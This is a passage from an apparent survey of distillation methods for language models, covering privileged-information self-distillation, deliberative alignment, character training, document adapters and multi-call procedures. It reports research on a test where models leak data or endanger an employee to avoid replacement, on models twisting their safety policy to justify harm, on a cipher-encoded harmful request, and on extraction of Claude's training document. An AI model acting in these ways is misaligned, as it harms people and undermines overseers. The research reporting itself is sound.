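Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how the information given to the teacher affects this drift. The teacher received a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rewording of the question. Each was written by a larger model, the student with its answers checked, or the student without checking. Changing the kind of information typically changed the drift per token by a factor of about 7, while changing its source changed it by a factor of 1.4.

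Students that drifted more did not reliably learn more or forget more. On a logic task where the original model scored 42.4%, accuracy rose by up to 49.5 points. On hard maths, eight of the nine students showed no clear change. Average scores across five older benchmarks never moved by more than 3 points, although scores on individual benchmarks fell by up to 8.3. Davion and Rui trained each student only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

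It is also unclear whether self-distillation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Robert and Qader cite one study in which it caused more and another in which it caused less, but the studies used different tests.

### What does the privileged information add?

A student can improve during self-distillation for reasons unrelated to the solution in the teacher's context. Zhao and colleagues trained their student with Qwen3's thinking mode off, but their teacher scored the student's text with thinking mode on. In thinking mode, the model writes a long deliberation before its response, though responses without it can still include working. The teacher and student would differ in this way even if the solution were removed.

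In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student gains when its teacher sees the solution. For each of 5,319 maths problems, they prepared six versions of the solution, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, along with a control in which the teacher saw only the problem. The control raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by 1.8 points. A polished solution raised it by 3.1, the bare answer and the full trace of nearly 5,000 tokens each by 2.4, and the answer to a different problem by 1.7. The polished solution's lead of 1.3 points over the control was no longer statistically significant after a correction for making six comparisons. On another model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every student was worse than when it started.

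Shrestha and Tessier got a stranger result with Qwen3-8B. They kept thinking mode off for both teacher and student and tested on four sets of maths problems. The model averaged 35.6% before training, 59.5% after training with a teacher that had the correct solutions, and 67.6% when the teacher had solutions to other problems instead. When the teacher used thinking mode, the student scored 59.4% if the teacher had the correct solution and 60.3% if it had none. The correct solution did help smaller models on some of the competitions. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once.

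These results suggest that much of the gain comes from drawing out abilities the model already had. But when a model is taught facts it has never seen, the gain must come from the training material, as it did for Shenfeld's student, which could not answer any of the disaster questions before training.

### Losing the habit of checking

Privileged information can also do harm. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that normally reason at length, leaving thinking mode on while the students wrote their training answers. The teacher saw full worked solutions. All five models got worse at competition maths, by 0.8 to 6.4 points, with the largest fall from 37.2% to 30.8%.

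Further tests on that model, Qwen3-1.7B, point to the solution as the cause. A larger teacher that saw only the problem raised the model's score to 39.2%, but the score fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw the solution. Both runs limited the student to 4,096 tokens, so training on short texts can't be the whole explanation.

The trouble seems to come from words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which a reasoning model uses when it starts to check its work or try another approach. A teacher with the solution in its context rarely needs them. In one incorrect answer, the student wrote "But wait", and the teacher with the solution gave "wait" a probability about 140 times lower than the student had. Training then makes the student less likely to write it. After training with a larger teacher that saw the solution, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. When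 that teacher didn't see the solution, the rate hardly changed.

A teacher that has the solution may push the student away from the words that begin a correction. The teacher can skip checking because it has the solution, but the student will have to work without it. This undermines the main argument for on-policy training, which is that the student writes its own mistakes and the teacher scores what follows.

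The trained students also wrote shorter answers, and their performance suffered mostly when the test allowed long ones. They did as well as before or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but the same or worse with a limit of 32,000 or more. Some developers shorten a model's reasoning on purpose, but here the shortening was a side effect.

Kaur and colleagues say their evidence doesn't prove that the missing words caused the lower scores, and a study by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that they did. Zhang's group confirmed, in both model families they tried, that training on long thinking-mode answers instead of short ones turned gains into declines. But the teacher lowered the probability of checking words with both kinds of answer, even though the student improved with the short ones. Relaxing the loss at those words barely changed how often the student used them.

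The harm does not always occur. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions with example answers that contained no written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers became only about 9% shorter. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered accuracy to 23.5%.

### Giving the teacher less, or trusting it less

The simplest remedy is to keep thinking mode off while the student writes its training answers. Kaur and colleagues found that this prevented the loss but did not improve Qwen3-4B, which scored 59.1% before training and 59.0% after.

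Another option is to show the teacher less. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, showing it only the final answer did less damage than showing it a full solution. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, replaced solutions of about 657 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens, such as the name of a method or a type of problem. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for students with 4 billion weights and 1.6 points for those with 8 billion, but the full solution did slightly better at 1.7 billion. These results show that hints can teach as well as solutions, but because the students trained with thinking mode off, they don't show whether hints would prevent the damage that Kaur and colleagues found.

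Robert and Qader propose a rule taken from robotics. Privileged information, which only the teacher sees, helps if the student could work it out from what it will see in use. In one driving experiment, a program with only a camera learned by imitating another program that had learned to drive with the exact layout of the road. This worked because the layout was visible in the camera's picture. By this rule, the final answer to a maths problem is a poor choice of privileged information, and a plan or a hint is better. In a comparison they cite, where a strong model taught a weaker one, the student scored 59.5 on a general-knowledge exam when the teacher saw the answer, 63.0 when the teacher saw nothing extra and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints.

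Other methods keep the full solution and change how far the student follows the teacher. Robert and Qader describe several:

- **AR-OPD** computes one set of teacher probabilities with only the first half of the solution and another with all of it. The target starts from the first set and moves 60% of the way towards the second. Cases in which the student took a shortcut fell by more than 20%.
- **Purified OPSD** also runs a teacher that sees the answer but not the problem. Whatever that teacher favours must come from the answer alone, so the method removes it from the target. The student's expressions of uncertainty then stayed about as common as before.
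- **ATESD** adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees as the student improves, which added between 1.0 and 2.3 points.
- **Entropy-Aware OPD** uses reverse KL throughout and adds forward KL wherever the teacher is itself unsure of the next token. These are the places where a student is most likely to settle on one option too early, as student B did with "refund".

Average accuracy can hide that last kind of narrowing. In one experiment that Robert and Qader cite, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

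## How well do rules and documents survive being trained in?

In the maths experiments, teachers saw a different worked solution for each question. A safety policy, a character description or a company handbook stays the same across conversations, so a student could in principle learn it once and use it everywhere. The student must remember a handbook and behave like a character, but with a policy it must also work out which rule fits a case that the policy doesn't mention.

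### Recalling a policy in writing

In December 2024 OpenAI described how it trained safety rules into its o-series, models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives these steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each request in a set sorted by type of risk, the software puts the relevant part of the safety policy into the model's system prompt. The model writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer.
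3. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the examples and fine-tunes the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, and the scoring model supplies the reward.

This is context distillation in which the student no longer sees the policy but still reasons in a chain of thought, where it learns to write down the relevant rules from memory and then apply them. In OpenAI's example, a user writes to o1 in a simple letter-substitution cipher, asking for a payment method that the police can't trace and telling the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses.

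OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Safety training usually improves one of these at the expense of the other. But o1 was also a newer kind of model than the others, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the policy training.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried the method on open models, with seven teachers and six students that had not previously been trained to reason. The teachers that gave the safest answers did not reliably produce the safest students. Weak teachers could also reduce a student's general ability. One 14-billion-weight student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight teacher.

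The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When Pathmanathan and Huang asked for eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time. On the unsafe answers, the student's word probabilities had moved less from those of the original model, which suggests that the old behaviour survived underneath the new. Choosing the answer whose internal activations looked least like the original model's cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, though it also lowered scores on maths and general knowledge by 8% and 11%. (The same model filtered the training data and judged the final answers, so the students may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.)

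The written reasoning may also matter less than it seems. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of four open reasoning models at the first token of their reasoning. Its predictions of whether the model would eventually refuse scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, regenerating the rest almost always led to the same decision. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and none of the four models became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

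If a model has in effect decided before it writes anything, the policy it then quotes may justify the decision rather than cause it. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't necessarily bad, because some requests are plainly harmful. None of the four models was o1.

### Rules without reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a different way to teach a model rules. Before showing it any examples of good behaviour, they trained it on many invented documents about the rules and the reasons for them.

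A toy experiment shows why this might help. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on identical conversations in which the assistant stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

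They then tried the method on a safety test in which the model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The training examples were single exchanges that looked nothing like this. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model acted harmfully.

| Model | Before safety training | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
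|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The middle column reproduces the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI added, so it understates what the full method can do. With up to 80,000 examples, that approach also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero. The documents therefore greatly reduced the amount of training data needed, but perhaps taught nothing that enough examples could not.

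Li and colleagues also found that a model can learn a rule and then misuse it. Models taught five rules without explanations sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policy to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations of the same length.

Training on documents doesn't always carry over to behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares two versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well and the other on the same number about AI systems that behaved badly. The first version did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. After further training in reasoning, the two differed little on most realistic conversations and on tasks where they acted as agents. The documents were mostly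 stories and reports about fictional AIs, though, and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow. Li and colleagues likewise found that their documents and examples worked much better together than either did alone.

### Training in a character

Developers also train models to have particular traits, such as curiosity or bluntness. A prompt can produce these traits too, but its influence fades over a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the prompt made up a shrinking share of their input.

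Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the character training methods that large AI companies use. They wrote a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements, for each of eleven characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a malicious one. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

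The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the student answered the same questions without it. Direct preference optimisation then made the student more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own, which pushed it away from its default manner as well as towards the new one.

In a further stage, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on this text, hoping the student would fill in details that the constitution had left out.

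To test how firmly the models held their characters, researchers told them to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then tried to identify which of the eleven characters had written each answer. Models with only a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models kept their characters best on average. Such persistence isn't always desirable. A prompted model that stops playing a role when asked is arguably doing what it should, and the malicious character persisted too.

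They also started conversations with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the classifier recognised the character in the continuation.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Teacher's answers, then the student's own text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

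Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general ability, although the results vary by test. Qwen with the character that puts humanity's wellbeing first fell from 54.7% to 47.9% on a test of truthfulness and rose from 59.5% to 70.2% on a test of common sense. They also found that trained models gave more coherent answers than prompted ones, but the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the teacher.

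### A taste for safe bets

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid gambling with resources, a trait they could measure more exactly. They wanted this trait because a misaligned AI that had it might accept a modest payment to cooperate with people rather than attempt a rebellion that could fail.

Their constitutions set the degree of caution with a formula, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is an amount in dollars and u is how much the model values it. A coin flip for $100 or nothing has an average u of −(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5) = −0.684, the same as a certain $38. The model should therefore take a certain $40 over the coin flip, but a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

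In the on-policy training, a frozen copy of each model, with the constitution in its prompt, scored the student's answers to open-ended questions about money, research budgets and other subjects. The researchers left out menus of numerical gambles because those made up the main test. With the constitution in the prompt, all four models did well. After training, the two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted teachers, but the two Qwen models improved early and then stalled at a much lower level. Dhoot and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, so a developer can't assume that a character that works as a prompt will also work when trained into the model.

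Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples of gambles usually didn't help and often made the students worse.

The trait sometimes spread further than intended. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, rejecting every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also became more likely to prefer a reward now over a better one later. Scores on a general-knowledge exam stayed within 1.5 points of their original level.

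### A constitution that the model can recite

The longest known example of a character description trained into a model is Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a document about its values that was not in its system prompt. According to Gizmodo, he claimed that ten attempts gave exactly the same text. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document, partly by supervised learning. She said most of the extracted versions were "pretty faithful" to it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), it is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the model's published system prompt.

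A model's weights can evidently hold most of a very long text. Anthropic has not said in these statements whether context distillation was part of the training. A model that can recite a document may also fail to follow it, as happened with the models that misused their own policies.

### Storing documents in adapters

The simplest test of how well a student has learned a handbook or a set of records is whether it can answer questions about the text as well as a model that is reading it. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) stored each document in its own adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the main model unchanged. For each of 300 paragraphs, they generated about 1,000 questions and distilled the teacher's answers into the adapter.

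They then tested the models on questions that people had written about the paragraphs. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched a correct answer.

| What the model has | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 13.5 |
| The right adapter | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| An adapter chosen by a search | 28.3 | 36.3 |
| The text of three paragraphs found by a search | 26.8 | 63.9 |
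| The text of the right paragraph | 42.0 | 78.2 |

The right adapter closed 78% of the gap between having no text and reading the paragraph for the small model, but only 46% for the larger one. The larger model was much better at using text in its context, and the adapter didn't capture most of that advantage. The paragraphs were also short, averaging 159 tokens. The larger model's gap remained on a score more lenient than exact matching, which gives credit for overlapping words. It scored 57.0 with the adapter and 85.4 with the text.

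Zheng and colleagues got far worse results when they trained a single adapter on one document after another. Each new document overwrote the earlier ones, and by the end neither model got any answers exactly right.

Even separate adapters reduced accuracy when they were active at the wrong time. Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.2% of common-sense questions correctly by itself, but 72.4% with an adapter for an irrelevant document switched on. Zheng and colleagues raised the score to 79.4% by switching the adapter off whenever the model using it had low confidence in the first token of its answer. That was still nearly 6 points below the original. A prompt can interfere in the same way, but a developer can see it and delete it.

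Caccia and colleagues, in *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025), combined the two approaches. They trained each adapter to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its word probabilities, and also studied giving the model passages of the text alongside the adapter. Zheng and colleagues point out that this work assumed the right adapter was already known.

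People also want a model to combine a document's facts with what it learned elsewhere. A model may store the name of a company's new chief executive in its adapter and the name of that person's spouse in its original weights, but fail to say who the chief executive's spouse is. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this by having a model write questions that need one fact from the document and one from outside it, such as the question about the spouse. Zheng's group used short questions with answers of at most 50 tokens, so their scores are weak evidence on whether a model can reason from what it has stored.

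### Keeping a short stand-in

A developer can also replace the prompt with something shorter instead of removing it. Eyuboglu's cartridges, the trained blocks of activations that replaced the Kalamang grammar book, work this way. According to Zheng and colleagues, such methods typically make the context 15 to 30 times shorter.

Gist tokens are a related method. During training, the model reads a prompt followed by a few special tokens, and an attention mask blocks all later tokens from attending to the prompt. Anything the model needs from the prompt must pass through the activations at those few positions. The trained model can then compress a new prompt in a single forward pass, while a cartridge needs a new training run for every document.

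Ordinary prompt caching also stores activations, but for every token of the prompt. The model loses no information, though the prompt still takes up its full space in the context window.

### When does training pay for itself?

The number of questions needed to recover the cost of training is:

N = T / (c₁ − c₂)

T is the cost of training, c₁ is the cost per question of supplying the prompt, and c₂ is the cost per question of whatever replaces it. Suppose training costs $100, the rulebook is 10,000 tokens long, and a distilled model costs the same to run as the original. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, the sums are:

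| Comparison | Saving per question | Questions to recover $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in rulebook against a fresh prompt | 8 cents | 1,250 |
| Trained-in rulebook against a cached prompt | 0.2 cents | 50,000 |
| Cached 500-token stand-in against a cached prompt | 0.19 cents | about 53,000 |

These sums leave out the cost of mistakes, which can easily exceed the cost of tokens. If the distilled model gets one more answer in a hundred wrong, and each wrong answer costs the business a dollar, the extra mistakes cost 1 cent per question. That is five times what the model saves compared with caching, so training never pays for itself.

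The case for training documents into a model is stronger when each question needs a different document, because the software can't reuse one cached prompt. Zheng and colleagues calculated that, with 4,000 tokens of context, choosing among three adapters took about 415 times less computation than reading the retrieved text. But with the adapters, their larger model's share of exact answers fell from 63.9% to 36.3%.

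Training rules into a model costs more if the rules change often. A rule in a prompt can be changed by editing a file, but changing one in the weights means training again and then checking that the old rule is gone. The unsafe habits that survived in Pathmanathan and Huang's student models suggest that it may not be. Askell described Claude's constitution as "still being iterated on" when she confirmed that it existed. If a rulebook changes every month, the model would need to answer 50,000 questions a month for training to match the cost of caching in the example above. Separate adapters make updates easier, since a developer can replace one and leave the rest alone, but they take up a lot of space. At the size Zheng and colleagues used, each adapter for the 7-billion-weight model holds about 160 million numbers to store a paragraph of 159 tokens.

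## Can a procedure of several model calls be reduced to one direct answer?

A procedure of several calls writes new text for every question, whereas a rulebook stays the same, and the student must answer new questions without that text. In 2024 Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to train four such procedures into Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model with 70 billion weights. On three of the five tasks they used, the student did better than the procedure it had learned from. It came close on a fourth and learned nothing useful on the fifth, school mathematics.

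### Keeping the answer and discarding the working

In symbols, a System 2 procedure takes a question x and the model p_θ, and returns some intermediate text z and an answer y:

S_II(x; p_θ) → z, y

A System 1 model returns only an answer:

S_I(x) = p_θ(x) → y

Yu and colleagues ran the procedure on a set of questions without an answer key, discarded z, and fine-tuned the model on hard targets to produce y from x alone.

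Some of the procedure's answers are wrong, and nobody can pick them out without an answer key. Yu and colleagues filtered the answers by consistency instead. For most tasks, they ran the procedure several times on each question, kept the majority answer, and dropped the question if there was no majority. For a task that compared two texts, they ran the procedure again with the texts in the opposite order and dropped the example if the verdict changed.

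Suppose a procedure gives the right answer 45% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over eleven wrong answers. In eight runs, the right answer gets at least five votes for about 26% of questions, while a wrong answer gets at least five for about one question in 6,000. A filter that required five votes would discard about three-quarters of the questions, but nearly every remaining answer would be right.

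The filter fails when the procedure makes the same mistake every time. Copies of one model often agree, whether or not they are right. In one test from *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), three copies answered 500 questions independently, and only two questions had no majority answer.

### Five tasks

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers or, for judging, how often the model's verdict agreed with a person's. The last two columns give the average number of tokens generated per question.

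| Task | Direct | Procedure | Student | Tokens, procedure | Tokens, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 42 | 26 |
| Coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 112 | 50 |
| Questions with a misleading hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 147 | 56 |
| Judging answers (Open Assistant) | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 2,118 | 4 |
| Judging answers (MT-bench) | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 2,063 | 4 |
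| School maths | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 270 | 18 |

Rephrase and Respond was the method for the first two tasks, the "Edgar Bob" last-letter puzzles and a set of coin questions. A coin question describes who does and doesn't flip a coin and asks whether it is still heads up.

The third task used System 2 Attention. A user asks who the father of Christopher Robin was and adds, "I think the answer is Roald Dahl but I'm really not sure". The first call rewrites the message without the user's opinion, and the second answers the cleaned-up version. This raised accuracy on questions with a misleading hint, but on questions without one it lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 69.3%. The student scored 78.6% on those. (There were only 50 of them, so a few points may mean little.)

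The judging tasks used Branch-Solve-Merge to decide which of two responses to a user's request is better, splitting the judgement into up to five criteria. A direct judge has a strong position bias, meaning its verdict depends on which response comes first. On MT-bench, a set of test conversations, swapping the order changed the direct judge's verdict in 80.9% of cases, the procedure's in 21.1% and the student's in 9.1%.

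The student judge trained only on Open Assistant conversations, so its MT-bench result is evidence that the skill carried over to different material. It also agreed with people more often than GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, did when judging directly. GPT-4 with a chain of thought did slightly better on MT-bench, at 73.8%.

### How can a student beat its teacher?

The student beat the procedure partly because it trained on the majority answer from eight runs, while the 44.5% for last letters is the accuracy of a single run. But this can't be the main reason, because when Yu and colleagues removed the filter, the student still scored 87.5%, almost twice the procedure's score. On the misleading hints, the student without the filter scored 78.6%, also above the procedure's 76.0%.

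The unfiltered student probably trained on more wrong answers than right ones. It could still learn the task because a single rule produces all the right answers to last-letters questions, while the wrong answers vary. Training updates towards that rule add up over the training set, and the others largely cancel, as noise in hard targets does. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

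A less impressive possibility is that the student only practised a narrow task. The last-letters training used 200 questions in one format and took three steps. To test this, Yu and colleagues distilled the model's direct answers instead of the procedure's answers. For last letters, they used the same consistency filter.

| Task | Direct | Student of direct answers | Procedure | Student of the procedure |
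|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0 | 69.5 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Coin flips | 56.1 | 54.5 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Judging (MT-bench) | 28.1 | about 61 | 64.5 | 72.4 |

(The figure of 61 is the average over the benchmark's eight categories of question.)

Practice on direct answers alone accounts for 39.5 of the 68 points gained on last letters and about three-quarters of the gain on MT-bench. The MT-bench result makes sense if the direct judge's main fault was inconsistency, since training on steady verdicts would correct that fault whichever method produced them. On coin flips, practice on direct answers did nothing, so the whole gain came from the procedure. A coin question has only two possible answers, so all wrong answers are the same, and a majority vote among poor answers is often wrong.

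People also put some of their own knowledge into the procedures. The rephrasing prompt for last letters told the model to separate the two words when it rewrote the question, which is most of the solution. For coin flips, adding "Flip means reverse" to the question raised the direct score from 56.1% to 66.8%, about half the gain from the full procedure. Adding a further instruction to answer yes or no lowered it to 52.9%. The student scored between 74.5% and 78.9% with all three wordings, so distillation had at least made careful prompting unnecessary.

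The student also avoids mistakes that the procedure introduces. In System 2 Attention, the call that answers the question never receives the original message, so it can't use anything lost in the rewriting. The student does receive the original, which may be why it did better than the procedure on questions with no misleading hint, where the rewriting had nothing to remove.

Not all of these students gave only an answer. The coin-flip student wrote 50 tokens on average to answer a yes-or-no question, so it could still have worked through the flips in its reply, even without the procedure's first call. The judge is a much clearer example of reducing a procedure to a direct answer, because it output only a four-token verdict. Yu and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out the merged assessment before the verdict. Averaged over the eight MT-bench categories, that version agreed with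 people about 69% of the time, compared with 72% for the version that gave only the verdict.

### The failure on school maths

For maths, the procedure was ordinary chain of thought. Yu and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and kept only the majority answer, without the steps. After 5,000 training steps, far more than for any other task, the student got 7.1% of test questions right. The original model got 7.6% when answering directly with eight solved examples in its prompt. A majority vote over ten of the student's answers raised its score only to 7.4%.

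Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, and the filter had removed only 12 of the 7,473 questions in the training set. But a student trained on last letters did very well even though 44.5% of its training answers were correct, so wrong answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Later evidence is consistent with this. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, fine-tuned five models on GSM8K questions paired with the correct answers but no steps. Four of the five got worse at GSM8K, with Qwen3-8B falling from 88.2% to 81.4% and Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 63.6%. Scores this high suggest that the models still wrote out some steps when tested, so the experiment isn't a direct repeat of the earlier one. The same kind of training on multiple-choice medical questions improved all five models by 3 to 8 points.

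Distillation may have worked for rephrasing a question, ignoring a hint and judging steadily because these all help a model apply an ability that it can already use in one pass. A chain of thought for a word problem supplies intermediate results that the next step needs, and the training discarded them. Yu and colleagues cite work from earlier in 2024 that did much better by removing the steps gradually, though its student models still fell short of a written chain of thought.

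### Picking the best of several attempts

In best-of-N sampling, one of the simplest multi-call procedures, the model writes N answers, a separate reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This works well but takes N times as much compute. The system also can't show an answer as the model writes it, because it can't choose until every candidate is complete. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live voice system that uses distillation for this reason. The developers find the model's lowest-scoring replies in real conversations, have the model try again, and train it to prefer the highest-scoring version to the lowest.

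Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, at Google DeepMind, worked out exactly what the student should aim for. For long answers, where the model almost never writes the same text twice, the formula is approximately:

π_BoN(y) ≈ N · p(y)^(N−1) · π(y)

Here π(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y, and p(y) is the share of its answers that score no better than y. With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others becomes 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely. An answer that beats only 20% becomes 0.03 times as likely, so the method mostly works by removing bad answers. The formula uses the ranking of the answers but not the size of their scores, which Sessa and colleagues think may make it harder for a model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

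The loss combines the two directions of KL divergence, usually with equal weight. The forward term trains the student on winning answers. The reverse term scores the student's own answers and penalises those that rank low.

Sessa and colleagues also avoided the need for a large N by repeating the process. The best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the best of four. A student that has learned best-of-2 can therefore be the starting point for another round of best-of-2, and ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. In their summarisation tests, students trained with a fixed N stopped improving early, while those trained with repeated rounds kept improving. Google used the method for its Gemma 1.1 models. However, a model trained hard enough against an imperfect reward model eventually learns to give bad answers that score well. They present the method as a form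 of iterated amplification, but that comparison needs more care than they give it.

A student trained to imitate best-of-N still writes an ordinary answer, and it can reason first if the model normally does. Distillation removes only the other N − 1 attempts.

Distilling several model calls into one is not always the best way to use them. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of distillation can at most match best-of-N on the original model. The alternative is to keep sampling N answers in use and train the model for that setting, which teaches it to mix its best answers with more varied ones. In reinforcement learning, *FASTER* (2026) reports that a single policy trained to copy the best of N candidate actions did substantially worse than a method that kept several candidates and learned to filter them early. The suggested reason is that the scorer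 was changing during training, so the student's target kept changing too.

### Debates and teams

Several copies of a model can also discuss a question. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), each copy answers, then reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. The copies tended to be "agreeable" and to converge, but prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

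In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) used such debates to train small models without an answer key. Three copies of a model debated for two rounds. Solutions that reached the majority answer became good examples, and the rest became bad ones. The figures below are for Llama-8B answering alone.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
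|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 57.9 |
| Imitating the majority's solutions | 23.2 | 42.1 |
| Preferring the majority's solutions to the minority's | 46.0 | 77.4 |

Plain imitation, the closest match to what Meta's earlier team had done, achieved nothing on one test and did harm on the other. The student needed to see bad solutions as well as good ones. (The researchers limited answers to 256 tokens, and some of the gain came from learning to finish in time, but they found that the models still improved when they lifted the limit.)

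The debate itself contributed less. With the same kind of preference training, a simple vote among independent answers also helped all four models on GSM8K, and debate added another 1.4 to 7.9 points. Rewarding answers that matched the simple vote was riskier, lowering two of the four models' scores by 13.5 and 22.3 points. This shows that a consistency signal can lower accuracy when the majority is often wrong. Weak models also don't always produce a majority. Before training, the three copies of the smallest model, Qwen-2B, all gave different answers to 45.6% of GSM8K questions.

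Luo and colleagues distilled debates among five copies of Qwen3-32B into smaller models. Their most reliable method trained a second model to score each step of a solution, then trained the student with reinforcement learning to write steps that scored well. The gains depended heavily on the student. On GSM8K, Gemma-7B improved from 51.1% to 63.6%, while Qwen3-8B, which started at 88.2%, reached at most 89.2%. Since the teacher was much larger than the students, some of this improvement would probably have come without any debate. Debates among 10 or 20 copies helped the student with 8 billion weights a little more, but did not help the one with 0.6 billion.

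Other projects use teams with different roles or different models. *Deep Research* (2025) describes Chain-of-Agents, which trained one model on 16,433 filtered records of specialised agents solving tasks as a team. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teacher models answer separately, read each other's answers and revise, with a reminder that they don't have to agree. The result then guides on-policy distillation. It is unclear how much a team adds. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent does better than a team on questions that require linking several facts, when both are allowed the same amount of reasoning.

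In the studies by Samanta's and Luo's groups, training replaced a discussion among several copies of a model with one written solution. This saves a great deal of computation, but the students still write out their reasoning instead of answering directly.

### A grader that learns from an expert

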